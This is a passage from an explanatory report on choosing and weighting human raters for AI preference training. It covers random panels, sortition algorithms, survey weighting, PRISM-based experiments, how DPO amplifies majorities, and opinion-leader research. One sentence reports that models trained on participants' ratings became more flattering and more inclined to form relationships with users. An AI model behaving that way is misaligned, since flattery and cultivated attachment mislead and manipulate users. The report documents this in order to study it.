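A developer might also need fewer people if it combines their answers in a better way. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) tested this with 39 crowdworkers in Thailand, who all answered the same 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale from −5 to +5. One question was how comfortable they felt discussing politics with relatives of other generations at holiday gatherings.

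The researchers split the workers at random into groups of 20 and 19, and used answers from the 20 to predict how the 19 had spread their answers over the scale. They compared two methods. Regularized averaging pulls the spread of answers in the smaller sample part of the way towards the usual spread across all questions. The learned method is a small neural network, which the researchers trained on both groups' answers to some questions and tested on other questions.

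On the 11-point scale, the learned method needed about 54% fewer people to predict as well as averaging did. On a 5-point scale it needed about 44% fewer, so ten people were enough to match the average of 18. With yes/no answers, it needed about 17 people instead of 18. The workers answered only once, on the 11-point scale, and the researchers merged its points to make the coarser scales.

When raters answer on a scale, averaging discards information that the network can use. To predict what share of people will answer 0 or lower, averaging uses only whether each rater did. Suppose a rater who nearly always answers −4 gives a question −1. Averaging treats this the same as a −5, but the network can learn that −1 is high for this person and that others probably gave the question a positive score. If the question had allowed only yes or no, this rater's no would not have contained that information.

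This matters for RLHF, where developers often discard how strongly a rater preferred an answer. When Kagrecha and colleagues scored the two methods on predicting that kind of reduced signal, the savings fell to 36% on the 11-point scale and 29% on the 5-point scale. The learned method also needs training answers. In their worked example, averaging uses 20 raters on each of 10,000 questions, or 200,000 ratings. The learned method uses 14 raters per question, plus another 20 on each of 1,000 training questions, for a total of 160,000 ratings, or 20% fewer. The researchers did not train a reward model on the result, and they used survey questions rather than comparisons of two answers.

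The target was also only 19 people. Even if they had been drawn by lottery from all Thais, their answers to a question that splits the country 60/40 would have a standard error of 11 points. A method could predict the 19 perfectly and still be 20 points wrong about Thailand. The group would also have a 38% chance of including nobody from a 5% minority. The network trained on the same 19 people it later predicted, so some of its advantage may come from learning their particular habits, which would not carry over to a different 19. Both groups came from the same pool of crowdworkers, so the results would not reveal any differences between crowdworkers and other Thais. The experiment is good evidence that averaging wastes information, but much weaker evidence that ten people can stand in for a public.

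### Guarantees for a panel that makes a choice

Simulations and experiments test random panels on particular datasets. Mathematicians have also tried to prove how well such panels do in general, which requires stronger assumptions.

Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024), in *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, treat people and options as points in a space, where the distance from a person to an option measures how much that person dislikes it. Distances have to obey the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The best option for the population is the one with the smallest total distance from everybody, and the panel picks the option with the smallest total distance from its own members. Distortion measures how much worse the panel does:

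distortion = expected total distance of the panel's choice / total distance of the population's best option

A distortion of 1 is perfect. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people are at distance 0 from option A and distance 1 from option B, and the distances are reversed for the other 400. The total distance is 400 if A is chosen and 600 if B is chosen. A random panel of 25 chooses A about 85% of the time, so the expected total distance is about 431 and the distortion is 431/400, or about 1.08. A panel of five has a distortion of 1.16.

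If the split were 510 to 490, a panel that always chose wrongly would have a distortion of only 1.04. So distortion stays low on close questions, even though these are the ones on which small panels most often get the majority wrong. This measure seems reasonable if the developer wants results that suit people overall, but low distortion won't reassure someone who thinks the majority has a right to decide.

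The paper's most general result is that when panel members are chosen by a lottery that gives everyone an equal chance of a seat, the distortion is always below 3, for any number of options, even if the panel is a single person. A panel chosen without randomness can have a distortion of nearly 5 when it is small compared with the population.

A panel drawn uniformly, so that every possible group of a given size is equally likely, can do much better. With m options, its distortion is at most 1 + ε if its size is of the order of

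ln(m/ε) / ε²

The size of the population does not appear in this formula. The number of options has little effect because the chance that a panel chooses any one bad option shrinks exponentially as the panel grows. The margin ε matters far more, since halving it requires at least four times as many people. Caragiannis and colleagues also prove that no selection method can improve much on this rate when the number of options is very large.

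The explicit constants in the proof are large. For ε = 0.1, it guarantees the result with about 10,000 people when there are two options and about 15,000 when there are 100. These numbers are sufficient for any question, but typical questions need fewer people. In the 60/40 example, 25 people were enough to meet the same margin.

Giving everyone an equal chance of selection is not enough for this stronger guarantee. Suppose a river divides a town's residents in half, and a coin toss decides whether the panel is everyone on the left bank or everyone on the right. Each resident has a 50% chance of a seat and the panel contains half the town, but its distortion can be close to 2 because all its members come from the same side.

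Distortion is also an average over the panels the lottery might produce. With extremely bad luck, a panel of ten in a city of 100,000 could consist of the only ten people who favour some option, and its choice would have a distortion of nearly 10,000. Caragiannis and colleagues show that a lottery can limit this risk by grouping similar people and drawing one from each group. The worst possible panel of three or more then has a distortion of at most 127, however large the population. That is still very bad, but this lottery also did better on average in their experiments.

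Those experiments used survey data on 2,498 Austrians and 32,561 Americans, with panels of up to 40. The average distortion of uniformly drawn panels fell quickly towards 1. But the researchers calculated distances from personal characteristics, such as sex, marital status and education in the American data, and the "options" were other respondents. The experiments therefore tested whether a panel could find someone close to the demographic middle, which is easier than matching the public's opinions.

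### Guarantees for a model that answers many questions

AI training differs from a panel choosing one option because a developer uses scattered judgements to decide how a model will answer countless questions. Qiu (2024) models this case in *Representative Social Choice*. Each data point pairs a randomly drawn question with a randomly drawn person's opinion on it. The developer uses these pairs to choose one policy, meaning a complete set of answers, from a list of candidates.

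For yes/no questions, the number of pairs needed is

c × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

With that many pairs, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every candidate policy agrees with the sample at a rate within ε of its rate of agreement with the population. The policy that agrees with the most sampled pairs then has a population agreement rate at most 2ε below that of the best candidate. For example, if ε = 0.02 and the best candidate would agree with people 75% of the time, the chosen one will agree at least 71% of the time.

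V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible the set of candidates is. It is the largest number of questions on which the candidates can produce every possible pattern of answers. If the only candidates are "always refuse" and "always comply", V is 1, because neither can refuse one request and comply with another. If the developer can set the answers to 50 questions independently, V is 50. A more flexible set of candidates requires more data because one of them may fit chance features of the sample instead of the public's views.

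Qiu leaves the constant c unspecified, so the formula shows how the requirement grows but doesn't give a number of raters. A large language model can produce so many patterns of answers that any number from the formula would probably be far too large to be useful. The formula also assumes that each pair comes from a fresh draw from the population, which is hard to meet in practice. For example, 20 people who each judge 1,000 questions do not supply 20,000 independent pairs.

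With three or more options per question, some problems remain however many people the developer asks. Qiu extends a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to random samples. A developer might want a method to respect unanimous preferences, to rank two options only by how people rank those two, and to settle on a ranking whenever the public is not evenly split between them. If every combination of rankings is allowed, no method based on samples can do all three for every population. If a public were divided like the 23 voters in the earlier example, a random panel of 10,000 would almost certainly reproduce their cycle of majorities, and the developer would still have to decide how to break it.

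## Matching a small panel to a population by quotas, lotteries and weights

Many of the people drawn for a panel decline, so the volunteers who remain are a skewed group. College graduates, for example, accept invitations more often than other people (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021, *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*). Crowdwork platforms have the same problem, since everyone on them chose to sign up. An organiser can choose a panel that matches the population from the skewed pool, or keep the whole pool and give some people's answers more weight.

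### Quotas and weights

A quota sets the lowest and highest number of seats for people with a given trait. A panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women. Organisers usually set quotas for one trait at a time, so a panel can meet all of them and still combine traits in different proportions from the population. A panel of only younger women and older men, in equal numbers, would meet quotas of half women and half over-50s.

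Survey statisticians more often use weights. In post-stratification, they sort people into groups and give each person

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the pool

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, give an example with two groups that are equally common in the population. Group A supplies two-thirds of the raters and group B one-third, so each rater from A gets a weight of 0.5/0.667 = 0.75 and each rater from B gets 0.5/0.333 = 1.5. Suppose 30% of A and 60% of B find a tweet offensive. The unweighted estimate would be 40%, while the weighted estimate is the correct 45%.

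Uneven weights reduce precision, just as uneven workloads do. With six As and three Bs, the effective number of raters falls only from nine to eight. But if B made up half the population and only 5 of 100 raters, each B would have a weight of 10 and the effective number would fall from 100 to 19.

Weights and quotas both assume that the members of a group who are in the rater pool think like those outside it. If the only pensioners on a crowdwork platform are unusually keen on computers, recruiting more of them or giving them extra weight won't make their views typical of pensioners.

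PAIR applies this kind of weighting to training data by copying labels. In the example, multiplying the weights by 4/3 turns them into 1 and 2, so every label from a B goes into the dataset twice. Eckman and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 3,000 tweets, where the As were less likely than average to call a tweet offensive and the Bs were more likely, by 5 to 30 percentage points. A classifier trained on labels from too few Bs was worse at estimating what share of people would call a tweet offensive. Copying the Bs' labels brought its performance close to that of a classifier trained on a balanced pool. The mix of raters made little difference to the accuracy of yes/no verdicts. For hate speech, a label raters applied in only about 17% of judgements, copying helped only on tweets where raters were closely divided. The simulation assumed that the Bs in the pool were exactly like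 those outside it, so it did not test that assumption, which is the one most likely to fail in practice.

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets a developer choose the mix of raters when the system gives a verdict. A model first learns to predict how each rater would label a new item. The developer then asks for a jury, perhaps six women and six men, and the system picks raters who fit and combines their predicted votes. The developer can easily change who is on the jury, but the jurors never see the new item, so the quality of the verdict depends on how accurate the predictions are.

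### A lottery that looks after the least likely volunteer

Quotas usually make it impossible to give every volunteer the same inclusion probability (chance of a seat). How unequal the chances are depends on how the organiser picks among the panels that meet the quotas.

Suppose a club wants a panel of one man and one woman, one under 50 and the other over. Its volunteers are eight younger men, two younger women, one older man and one older woman. The panel has to be either a younger man with the older woman, or a younger woman with the older man. If the club tosses a coin between these two kinds of panel, each younger man has a 6.25% chance of a seat and each younger woman has 25%. If it picks the first kind 80% of the time, each younger volunteer has a 10% chance, the older woman has 80% and the older man has 20%. These chances are still very unequal, but no lottery that meets the quotas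 can give everyone more than 10%.

LEXIMIN, an algorithm by Flanigan and colleagues, would choose the 80/20 lottery. It makes the smallest inclusion probability as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. A real pool has too many possible panels to list, so the algorithm starts with a few and finds the fairest lottery over them. It then adds the panel that would improve the lottery most, and repeats this until no other panel would help. A single random draw from the final lottery then selects the panel.

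Earlier algorithms filled the seats one person at a time, avoiding choices that looked likely to break a quota later. Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with a widely used one, LEGACY, on data from ten real assemblies. In nine of them, LEGACY gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection. In the largest, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so an equal chance would have been 6.4% each. LEGACY gave at least one person a chance of 0.03% or less, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6%. Across the ten assemblies, the smallest chance LEXIMIN gave anyone was between 26% and 65% of an equal chance. By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies, had used LEXIMIN for more than 40 panels.

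LEXIMIN is fair to the people who volunteered, but it can't select anyone who didn't respond to the invitation. It matches the panel to the population only on traits for which the organiser set a quota.

### Who chooses the model and who has to use it

To test any of this on AI feedback, researchers need to know who gave each judgement. *PEARL* (2026) compared preference datasets and found only one public dataset, PRISM, that identifies its raters, describes them, and has them score several answers to the same prompt. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through the crowdwork platform Prolific in late 2023. The participants filled in a survey about themselves, then talked with 21 language models and scored the replies from 1 to 100, with the numbers hidden from them. The team set quotas for age, sex and ethnicity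 in samples of 300 people each from the United States and the United Kingdom. The participants as a whole are still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all speak English.

Kirk and colleagues used it to test how a small group's choice of model affects everyone else. They drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the American sample, took the model each group rated highest on average, and measured how much the whole sample liked it. They also drew groups of 100 containing only men, only white people, or only people aged 45 and over. They repeated this many times and did the same with the British sample.

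Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the sample as a whole liked less. In the American data, groups of men made worse choices for the whole sample than mixed groups of the same size. All-white groups seemed to make slightly better choices than mixed groups for the sample on average, but those choices left non-white participants worse off.

This experiment probably overstates the benefit of large groups somewhat, because its "public" had at most about 300 members and a group of 100 was a third of it or more. Even so, 100 people were often too few to settle on a winner. In a related test on the whole dataset, random groups of 100 spread their support fairly evenly over the top ten models. No model suited most people. When the most popular model in the American sample competed with three others, participants chose it only 45% of the time.

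### A panel of 145 against the full pool

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, trained models on feedback from raters chosen in different ways. They wanted a panel that matched American adults on seven traits: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category's share could differ from its target by up to a tenth of that target. The largest panel they could draw from PRISM within those limits had 145 raters. They used the LEXIMIN algorithm to run the lottery.

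They compared five versions of Llama, Meta's family of open models:

- the base model, with no training on preferences;
- a full-pool model, trained on every usable PRISM comparison;
- a US-sample model, trained on PRISM's own representative American subset;
- a panel model, trained only on the 145 people from one draw of the lottery;
- a weighted model, trained on the full pool with each rater weighted by inclusion probability.

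All the trained versions used direct preference optimization and the same number of training steps. They were judged against a constitution of 75 clauses from a separate public consultation of about 1,000 Americans. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each clause, 3,000 in all, and ranked the five models' answers to each question five times. The table shows each model's average score over all 15,000 rankings, with four points for first place and none for last. The scores are for the largest Llama, with 8 billion parameters.

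| Model | Raters | Comparisons | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| Base | none | none | 1.49 |

In head-to-head comparisons, the panel model beat the full-pool model 61.8% of the time and the US-sample model 57.6% of the time. The weighted model beat the full-pool model 52.0% of the time. The ranking was the same for Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Sana and colleagues report that the advantage of their methods grows with model size. The panel's lead over the US sample and the small gain from weighting did grow, but the panel's lead over the full pool rose from 0.49 points to 0.56 and then fell to 0.53 as model size increased.

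A model trained on the judgements of 145 people did at least as well as one trained on those of 1,394, with a tenth of the data. Sana and colleagues attribute this to demographic representativeness, but there are several reasons to doubt that explanation.

The researchers matched the panel to American demographics but didn't require members to live in the United States. Only 56 of the 145 members were there, another 27 were in the United Kingdom, and the rest were elsewhere. The 230 people in the US sample did worse than the panel on an American constitution, the opposite of what one would expect if similarity to the American public were what helped.

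The weighted model is an even better test of whether the demographic mix explains the panel's advantage. Sana and colleagues prove that its training objective equals the average objective over all the panels the lottery could have drawn. If the mix were responsible, weighting should have gained about as much as a typical panel, but the weighted model won 52.0% of the time, compared with 61.8% for the panel model. Training on the average objective need not give the average of the models trained on each panel, but a gap this large suggests that most of the panel's advantage came from something other than its demographic mix.

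The result might have been luck, since the researchers drew only one panel. They calculated the 95% confidence interval for its win rate over the full pool, 60.2% to 63.4%, by resampling the judge's rankings, so the interval doesn't include how much the result would change with a different 145 people.

Dataset size may also explain the table's order, which runs from the smallest dataset to the largest, apart from the base model. With equal numbers of steps, the full-pool model trained on each comparison twice and the panel model about 20 times. Sana and colleagues partly addressed this by retraining the two small-data models for fewer steps, until their parameters had changed about as much as those of the other models. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank a little. But the panel model still trained on each comparison about 12 times, and repetition may make a model's style more consistent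 in a way the judge favors.

Another difference is that the full-pool version counted every comparison once, so people with long conversations had more influence. In the panel and weighted versions, a rater's influence did not depend on how many comparisons they made. PRISM limited this difference by asking everyone for six conversations, but even the small gain from weighting could come partly from it.

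Finally, GPT-5.2 judged the answers instead of humans. Its rankings were largely consistent when repeated, but Americans might rank the answers differently. It also chose the longer answer 53.7% of the time. This mild bias is unlikely to explain the panel's lead, but it is about as large as the weighted model's advantage.

Training models on several random panels of 145 as well would have resolved most of these doubts. The paper mentions random baselines when it describes how to estimate inclusion probabilities, but reports no results for them in the main text or appendix. Without that comparison, the experiment is decent evidence that a developer can discard nine-tenths of PRISM without harm, but weak evidence that quotas are the reason.

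### How much of raters' disagreement demographics explain

Quotas and weights can help only to the extent that people with the same demographics tend to agree. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) measured this in eight datasets where people had judged whether text or images were offensive or unsafe. Its statistical model separates differences between items from differences between raters, such as one person being consistently stricter than another. Age, gender and (where available) ethnicity accounted for an average of 5.25% of the differences between raters. A rater's cultural zone, such as Latin America, accounted for 5.08%.

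About 95% of the variation is therefore among people who share the traits used in a typical quota. If those traits do explain 5.25% of the variance in raters' personal averages, a perfectly matched panel of 145 would be about as precise as a random panel of 153 (145/0.9475). Matching would then improve precision about as much as adding eight raters.

Matching does more to prevent bias. On the same scale, a demographic group's average would typically differ from the public's by 0.23 (√0.0525), about the same as the standard error of 19 random raters. With fewer than 19 raters, sampling error is likely to matter more than the bias from drawing them all from one group. With 1,000 raters from one group, the sampling error falls to 0.03 but the bias is still 0.23. Demographic matching is therefore most useful for large pools, where people pay less attention to it because the number of raters seems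 reassuring.

An average can also hide large effects on particular items. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that if the raters' cultures were ignored, about 10% of items in these datasets would pass as safe even though people from some cultural background judge them unsafe. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, found a similar pattern in two datasets of hateful and offensive comments. Once they allowed for each rater's personal strictness, no rater trait had a clear effect by itself. But in one of the datasets, hateful words raised older raters' offensiveness ratings more than younger raters'. An age quota would therefore matter mainly for comments that contain hateful words.

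How much raters' demographics reveal about their ratings also depends on what they are rating. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found that demographics gave a strong signal about ratings of toxicity and politeness, but a weak one about ratings of the safety of chatbot conversations.

People's earlier answers usually predict their ratings better than their demographics do. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained language models to predict how individuals would rate a text. Adding a rater's gender, age, race and education barely improved the predictions, whereas training on that person's own ratings improved them by a relatively large margin. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) used short written descriptions of raters' values, inferred by a language model from their ratings. These descriptions contained more useful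 information than demographics, and grouping raters by them explained more of the variation than grouping by the most predictive demographic traits. A developer could ask volunteers to judge 20 sample answers and set quotas on the patterns in their responses. But no census or comparable source gives the share of people who dislike chatty answers, so somebody would first have to ask a good random sample of people to judge the same 20 answers.

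Some evidence also suggests that the choice of raters matters less than one might expect for everyday conversation. Two years after PRISM, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of its participants to talk with four models without knowing which was which. One model had learned from the participant's own earlier ratings, and another from everyone's ratings pooled together. Participants liked both better than a generic model, but they liked the personal one only marginally better than the pooled one. A single person's ratings may be too few to learn much from, or most of what the models learned may have been common to nearly all the raters. Both models became wordier, more flattering and more inclined to form a relationship with the user. If these habits are the main thing models learn from the ratings, almost any panel would produce them, and making the panel representative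 would not improve them.

### Why a matched panel can still train an unmatched model

Even if a developer solves all these problems and has a panel that splits exactly as the public does, 60% for answer A and 40% for answer B, a model trained on the panel's choices will usually not produce them in those proportions.

The reason is in the training formula. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, set out the standard solution, which says how often the fully trained model gives each answer:

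odds of A over B = starting odds × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores the training assigns to the answers, and β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. Under the standard assumption about how raters choose, a 60/40 split in favor of A means that e^(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, the trained model's odds of giving the majority's answer are 1.5^(1/β) to 1. With β = 0.1, a common value that Sana and colleagues also used, the odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives the majority's answer about 98% of the time.

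| Panel's split | Majority's answer at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 90/10 | 90% | 99% | nearly 100% |

These figures are where training would end up with unlimited data, and real training runs may stop short of that. The result also depends on the starting model. If it gave answer A only 10% of the time before training, a 60/40 panel would raise that to about 87%.

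Setting β to 1 would make the model reproduce the panel's split on every question, including those where a developer doesn't want it to. If 99% of raters prefer a safe answer to a dangerous one, for example, a developer does not want the model to give the dangerous one 1% of the time. A low β suits questions where disagreement is mostly error, but on questions of taste or values it turns a modest majority into near unanimity.

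This is not always a bad outcome. If users split 60/40 and each wants the answer they prefer, a model that always gives the majority's answer satisfies 60% of them. A model that mixes its answers 60/40 satisfies only 52% on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The mix looks better if the same 40% would otherwise lose every time, or if millions of users would otherwise hear only one side of a moral question.

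Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, nine people in ten slightly prefer answer B, while the tenth finds it deeply offensive. Under the example's scores, B is worse than A on average, because one person's strong dislike outweighs nine mild preferences. But raters would choose B in about 56% of comparisons, and at β = 0.1 the trained model would give B about 92% of the time. Changing the panel's make-up would not fix this, because the panel already matches the population perfectly.

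With more than two answers, standard training ranks them by how often each wins against the alternatives in the dataset, much like a Borda count. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally large groups of readers. One loves long summaries, one loves short ones, and the third mildly prefers medium ones. The method ranks medium summaries first, even though long and short ones have higher average scores and nobody strongly wants medium ones. The ranking can also change when the developer samples some answers more often than others, even if the raters and their opinions stay the same.

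Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average score from anonymous comparisons. But if the data include pairs of comparisons made by the same person, a developer can estimate how much people differ and partly correct for it.

### Training for proportions or for the worst-off group

One response to this problem is to train the model to answer in proportion to the public's views. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, do this without knowing who belongs to which group. For each option, they find the rival that does best against it and record the share of people who prefer the option to that rival. This share is an upper limit on the share who rank the option first, and the model gives each option with a probability proportional to it.

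With two options, the method reproduces a 60/40 split exactly. With more, it is approximate, as the 23 voters from the earlier example of voting methods show. Option A does worst against C, where 8 of the 23 prefer it. The corresponding numbers are 11 for B and 10 for C, which sum to 29, so the model gives the three options with these probabilities:

| Option | Voters who rank it first | Probability in the model |
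|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 28% |
| B | 39% | 38% |
| C | 26% | 34% |

Every option gets at least 79% (23/29) of its fair share. Kim and colleagues prove that a minimum of this kind always holds, although it is lower when many options compete closely.

The drawback is that the model often gives answers most people like less. Some questions have an option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote, and Kim and colleagues prove that no method can always choose that option and also guarantee each group a share. They tested their method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard RLHF recommended films that won 78% of comparisons with a random recommendation, but it gave some groups' favourites no chance. The proportional method won only 60%, but every group's favourite got at least 49% of its fair share. Developers can adjust a setting to get a result between the two. Kim and colleagues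 also trained a small language model, using another AI model to simulate the raters. The most proportional setting did better than direct preference optimization when the groups differed in the expertise they wanted, and worse when they differed in the style they liked.

Minimum-group methods instead train the model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. MaxMin-RLHF, the best-known example, fits a separate reward model to each group's comparisons and then raises the lowest group's score. This protects a minority that would always be outvoted, but the developer has to know or guess the groups, and a group that dislikes everything can hold back improvements for everyone else.

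Shirali and colleagues raise a more basic objection: comparisons can show how far apart two answers are for one person, but not where that person's scale starts. If a developer added five points to all of one group's scores, the group would make the same choices but might no longer be the worst off. Choosing the worst-off group therefore depends on an assumption about where each group's scale starts, which can't be tested with comparisons. Ranking answers by their average score avoids this problem, because the added points raise every answer's average equally.

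Small groups also supply too little data for a reliable reward model of their own. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated an earlier experiment with film reviews, in which a majority liked positive reviews and a minority liked short ones. MaxMin-RLHF served the two groups about equally well only when the minority made up around 20% of the data. Mukherjee and colleagues propose learning the tastes that all groups share from the whole dataset, and using each group's own data only to learn how its tastes differ. They report win rates up to 20% higher than MaxMin-RLHF's, but the gain depends on the groups sharing some tastes.

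A demographically matched panel is a poor source of data for a minimum-group method, because a minority that makes up 5% of the population gets only about seven of 145 seats. A developer who wants a usable model of that minority's preferences might instead recruit 40 of its members and 105 other people. This panel can still estimate the public's average if each group is weighted back to its true share, but the estimate will be only about as precise as one from 115 equally weighted raters.

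## Opinion leaders as raters

A panel that mirrors the public shows what people think when they answer. But people pick up many of their opinions from one another, and they listen to some people much more than to others. At the school considering curry, a few pupils may care a lot about food, and the rest may end up liking whatever those few like. A developer might therefore want to ask only the people whose views spread, since a few of them could show where everyone's opinion is heading. Whether this works depends on how much influence those people have and how close their views are to those of the people they influence.

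### The two-step flow

In 1940 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues followed a panel of voters in Ohio through the presidential campaign. They found that conversation changed votes, though many scholars then thought of the public as isolated individuals with little defense against radio and newspapers. Katz (2022), a former colleague of Lazarsfeld, recalls in *His Master's Voice* that the researchers came to suspect that the people who changed others' votes followed political news more closely than the people they influenced. In this pattern, which Lazarsfeld called the two-step flow, ideas pass from the media to opinion leaders, and from them to people who pay less attention.

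An opinion leader here is a friend, neighbour or colleague, not a celebrity. Katz (2015), in *Where Are Opinion Leaders Leading Us?*, describes them as politically informed, confident and sociable, and says researchers found them in every social class. Their influence often depends on the topic. Young women were especially likely to lead on fashion, for example, while other people dominated conversations about politics. A developer who has found the opinion leaders on films therefore can't assume that the same people lead on assisted dying.

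*The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957) reviewed several follow-up studies and concluded that they largely confirmed the hypothesis. Thousands more studies of personal influence followed.

Even if the hypothesis is right, there is reason to be wary of using leaders as raters, because they differ from their followers in how much news they take in. In 1978 the sociologist Todd Gitlin objected that opinion leaders might simply pass on what the media tell them. If so, a panel of leaders would represent the newspapers better than it represented the public. Katz replies that leaders may also criticise the media and protect their friends from it, but he admits that this is mostly untested.

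### Do influential people move a whole public?

Someone who can persuade four friends can't necessarily change public opinion across a country. In *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, Watts and Dodds (2007) pointed out that the two-step flow never explained how influence over a few friends leads to influence over a whole public, and they used computer simulations to find out when it would.

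In Watts and Dodds's basic simulation, 10,000 people each have a random number of contacts. Everyone starts with option A, then one person switches to option B. Each of the others switches once a large enough share of their contacts has switched, and this threshold averages 18%. Watts and Dodds defined "influentials" as the 10% of people with the most influence, then compared the changes that influentials set off with those that average people set off.

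With an 18% threshold, a person with five contacts switches as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20%. A person with 12 contacts switches only after three of them do. Well-connected people are therefore hard to persuade, and a change spreads mostly through people with few contacts. Its chance of spreading widely depended much more on having enough of these easily persuaded people connected to one another than on who started it. When the average person had three contacts, influentials had about six, but the changes they started were barely larger than average. Watts and Dodds compare this to a forest fire, whose size depends on the wind and the dry wood rather than on the spark.

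Watts and Dodds did find exceptions. Influentials mattered more when the network was only just able to carry a large change, and more still in a version where the best-connected person had about 40 times as many contacts as the average. At one level of connectedness in that version, influentials set off changes more than ten times as large as average, although they had only about six times as many contacts. Watts and Dodds also tried a rule from epidemiology, in which every contact brings a new chance of persuasion, so well-connected people are the easiest to reach. Under that rule, influentials still started only slightly larger changes than other people.

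All of this comes from simulations, and Watts and Dodds say only field evidence can settle the question. They thought people with enormous personal influence were unlikely to exist, since they knew of no study in which anyone had directly influenced more than 100 others. They also left out bloggers and media personalities, so their results provide little evidence about a social media account with millions of followers.

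The simulations suggest that a developer who uses opinion leaders as raters could learn of a change in opinion either early or late. In densely connected networks under the threshold rule, the first people to switch had fewer contacts than average. A panel of the best-connected people would have kept reporting the old opinion while the new one spread.

### Trials in Indian villages

The strongest field evidence for choosing particular people comes from two large experiments in India, reported in *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2017). In 213 villages in Karnataka, the researchers told a few people in each village about a chance to win a mobile phone or money, then counted how many villagers phoned in. They told randomly chosen people in some villages, elders in others, and in others people whom villagers had named as good at spreading news. According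 to J-PAL's *Using Social Networks to Spread Word-of-Mouth Information Campaigns in Rural India*, villages where at least one of these "gossips" received the news made 65% more calls on average.

The second experiment, in 521 villages in Haryana, was about monthly vaccination camps. In villages where the nominees received the information, 22% more children were vaccinated each month.

These results are good evidence that it matters who starts spreading information. But they don't support choosing people for their high standing, because the nominees also spread news more widely than elders did. News of a free phone is also easier to pass on than a new opinion, because one conversation is enough for the news, while a person may want to hear the opinion from several friends before accepting it. Vaccination is closer to a change of opinion, since parents had to act, though it may have increased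 partly because more parents knew about the camps.

Other field studies give reasons to doubt that a leader's opinion reaches everyone unchanged. Watts and Dodds cite a 1987 study of personal recommendations in which 90% of the chains had more than one step and 38% involved at least four people. The last person in such a chain may never have met the first. Hahn (2024), in *Opinion Leadership*, describes a study that advised companies to approach moderately influential people, because the most influential are often too individualistic to adopt someone else's idea. Katz adds that researchers sometimes mistake friendship for influence. Two friends may agree because one persuaded the other, or because each dropped friends who disagreed.

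### How to find a leader

Researchers have identified opinion leaders in three ways, and each favours a different sort of person. Lazarsfeld's team asked people whether they saw themselves as influential. When somebody changed their vote and named another person as a reason, the team also interviewed that person. Later researchers mapped who talks to whom.

Self-report is the cheapest way to identify opinion leaders, but it favours confident people. One German version explicitly measures strength of personality. Katz notes that some surveys find more self-described leaders than followers. He suggests that leaders may be influencing one another, but some may also be overrating their own influence. Self-report can also miss people with real standing. Hahn describes a study of school nurses who knew a lot about a vaccine and supported it, but didn't consider themselves opinion leaders and rarely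 discussed it with parents.

Who gets nominated depends on the question. Asking people who changed their minds identifies those whose influence they noticed, but misses those they copy without realising it. Banerjee and colleagues asked villagers who would be good at spreading news, which favours people at the centre of village conversation. The researchers use a simple model to explain how villagers can identify these people. Villagers who often hear gossip about someone can infer that the person is well connected, without knowing the whole network. The nominees were not just the people with the most friends or the most power. Their position might also make them good at reporting what other villagers think, but that is a different task from giving their own opinion.

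A network map lets researchers calculate influence instead of relying on impressions. The simplest measure counts a person's contacts. A better one gives more weight to contacts who are influential themselves, so a person with only one listener can rank highly if everyone else listens to that listener. The drawback is that researchers have to find out who listens to whom on the topic in question, and a map of friendships or followers is only a rough substitute.

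Katz reports that the different methods tend to pick out the same people in the studies that compared them. But researchers disagree about how influential someone must be to count as an opinion leader. Watts and Dodds found definitions that ranged from influencing more than three or four people to influencing 14, and from the top 10% on a test to the top 32%. All the methods select people for their effect on others rather than for having typical opinions.

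### A group of one leader and two followers

A model named after the statistician Morris DeGroot makes it possible to calculate how much a leader's opinion counts in the end. Golub (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, introduces it with the saying that you are the average of the five people you spend the most time with. Everyone starts with an opinion, expressed as a number. In each round, everyone replaces it with a weighted average of the group's opinions from the round before:

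new opinion = sum of (attention paid to each person × that person's last opinion)

The attention each person pays adds up to 1 and includes the attention they pay to their own opinion.

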